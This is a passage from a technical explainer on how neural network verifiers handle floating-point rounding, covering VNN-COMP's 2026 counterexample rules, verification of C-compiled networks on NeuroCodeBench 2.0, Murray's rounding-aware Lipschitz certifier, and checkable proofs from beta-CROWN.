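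Ladner and colleagues explain that a tolerance can make two contradictory answers both count as correct, one for the original requirement and one for the relaxed version. They changed the rules in 2026. A counterexample must now satisfy the conditions on the input exactly, and the organisers run it with fixed versions of the software on a processor. There are three possible outcomes:

- If the output violates the requirement exactly, the tool gets full points, and any tool that answered "holds" receives the penalty.
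- If the output violates the requirement only with a tolerance of 10^−4, the tool still gets full points, but "holds" verdicts from other tools remain valid.
- Otherwise the answer counts as incorrect.

The reference program is a deployed network with its own rounding, while most tools prove statements about the real-valued network. A tool could therefore, in principle, lose 150 points for a correct proof if rounding in the reference program turns a tiny positive margin negative. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that their rule makes such borderline cases reproducible but can't make the answer independent of the implementation.

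Agate produced most of the incorrect results in 2026. Its developer describes it as an early implementation, and it received no credit for any "violated" verdict in the regular track. The other twelve tools had 180 incorrect results and 24,126 correct ones, so fewer than 1 in 100 of their definite answers were wrong. The published counts do not separate false proofs from missing counterexamples, or rounding errors from ordinary bugs. They also leave out every false "holds" verdict that no other tool refuted.

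### Verifying the code itself

Another approach is to verify the program instead of the mathematical network. Translating a network into C fixes the order of its operations, and software verifiers can already analyze C programs down to the exact bits, including floating-point rounding. Manino and colleagues tested eight of these verifiers on NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a set of 912 C programs ranging from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. The requirement holds for 450 programs and fails for 462, so a tool cannot do well by always giving the same answer.

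With 15 minutes of processor time per problem, the tools on average answered 11 percent correctly and 3 percent incorrectly. About one in five of their definite answers was therefore wrong, a much higher share than in VNN-COMP, although the problems differ. The tools could not reliably check more than one layer at a time. Many of the programs also call standard C library functions, such as the exponential, whose exact results depend on the implementation. Manino and colleagues gave the tools explicit code for these functions, but this hardly improved the results.

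Building the collection also provided a small test of whether verdicts about real-valued networks hold for code. Manino and colleagues took 208 problems from VNN-COMP for which tools had found counterexamples, and ran these counterexamples through the C versions of the networks. At least one counterexample still violated the requirement in 206 of the problems, and none did in the other two. Manino and colleagues had to trust the original verifiers for "holds" verdicts, because running a program on a few inputs cannot confirm a claim about all of them.

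### Leaving room for rounding errors

A verifier can also keep working with the real-valued network and require a margin large enough to absorb the rounding errors of the program. This needs a bound on those errors for every input in X. For sums, such a bound exists that does not depend on the order. In a sum of n numbers, each number goes through at most n − 1 additions, and each addition changes its result by a factor between 1 − u and 1 + u, where u is 2^−53 in double precision. The computed sum therefore differs from the true sum by at most about

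(n − 1)·u·(|x₁| + … + |x_n|),

as long as no intermediate result is too large for the number format. For 2^53 + 1 − 2^53, the bound is about 4, which covers both 0 and 1. The bound depends on the size of the numbers being added, so it can be large even when the result is small.

Murray applies this idea to Lipschitz certification, which declares x robust within distance ε, without any splitting, if its margin exceeds K·ε for a Lipschitz constant K. Now suppose that the computed margin differs from the real-valued margin by at most D throughout this ball. The computed margin at x may be too high by D, and the computed margin at a nearby input may be too low by D. A sufficient condition for the deployed network is therefore

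computed margin at x > K·ε + 2D.

With x = 0 and ε = 0.3 in the running example, the margin is 1 and K·ε is 0.9, so the check succeeds for any D below 0.05.

Rounding can also affect the certifier's own computation. Tobler and colleagues (2025) avoided this by writing a certifier that computes K and performs the check in exact rational arithmetic. They wrote it in Dafny, a programming language with built-in tools for proving that code is correct, but they note that the certifier's proof covers only the real-valued network.

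Murray tested whether this gap matters in practice. A Lipschitz certifier overestimates how fast the margin can fall, but the overestimate was not large enough to absorb all rounding errors. For each of three image classifiers in single precision, Murray found pairs of inputs that the program classified differently, although the certifier had declared one of them robust at the distance between them. These distances ranged from about 4·10^−8 to 2·10^−6. In half precision, which uses 16 bits per number, they reached about 0.009.

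Researchers usually certify these classifiers at distances between 0.141 and 0.3. At those distances, Murray's search found no false certificates for ordinary test images on the normally trained networks. But Murray shows that someone who controls the weights can cause false certificates at the same distances with almost no loss of accuracy. The certifier cannot detect the difference because it does not check rounding errors.

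Murray's own certifier adds the missing allowance. Before it can bound the rounding errors, it has to prove that no number in the calculation becomes too large for the format. It also needs an upper bound on K, which is too slow to compute in exact rational arithmetic for large networks. Murray instead computes the bound in double precision and tracks the rounding error. This is orders of magnitude faster, and the result is never too low.

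The resulting certifier rejects every certificate that the counterexamples had refuted, and takes only milliseconds per input. Allowing for rounding eliminated few certificates except on CIFAR-10, where measuring the rounding errors before deployment restored most of them. Murray compared the certifier with GPUPoly, part of the ERAN verifier, which also accounts for floating-point execution. On four of five image classifiers in single precision, GPUPoly certified almost nothing because its own allowance for rounding was too large.

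The guarantee assumes that the program rounds the result of every operation to the nearest floating-point number. It covers only fully connected networks whose activation functions need no rounding, which includes ReLU but excludes sigmoid and tanh. Murray proved the theory in Rocq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, but wrote the certifier in Python without verifying the code. An error in the Python code could produce a false certificate.

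### Proofs that another program can check

A user can check a counterexample by running it through the network, but a "holds" verdict usually comes with no evidence to check. A proof-producing verifier also records why it discarded each subproblem, and a much simpler program checks that record, so the user has to trust only the checker.

For a ReLU network, the record can consist of the splits and the multipliers that β-CROWN uses for split constraints. For the earlier subproblem with the margin 0.25 + x and the constraint x ≥ 0, the checker only has to confirm that β = 1 gives a lower bound of 0.25. It can do this in exact rational arithmetic, however the verifier found the multiplier. Rounding in the search weakens the bound only slightly, since β = 0.9999 still proves a lower bound of 0.2499.

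When the worst-case margin is zero, the multiplier may have to be exact, as it did for |x|/2, and the exact value may not be a floating-point number. For example, suppose the output of ReLU(x) on [−1, 1] must be at least a third of the input. On the active side, only β = 2/3 gives a lower bound of zero. The closest double gives about −4·10^−17, so the verifier must supply the multiplier as a fraction.

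Proofs can also be long. A proof needs an entry for each discarded subproblem, and a binary search tree of the average size in the β-CROWN experiments ends in about 104,000 of them. VNN-COMP does not yet require proofs for "holds" verdicts, but Ladner and colleagues list this as a long-term goal. Checking such a proof guards against errors in the verifier's computation, but the proof still concerns the real-valued network unless the checker also requires an allowance for the deployed program's rounding errors.
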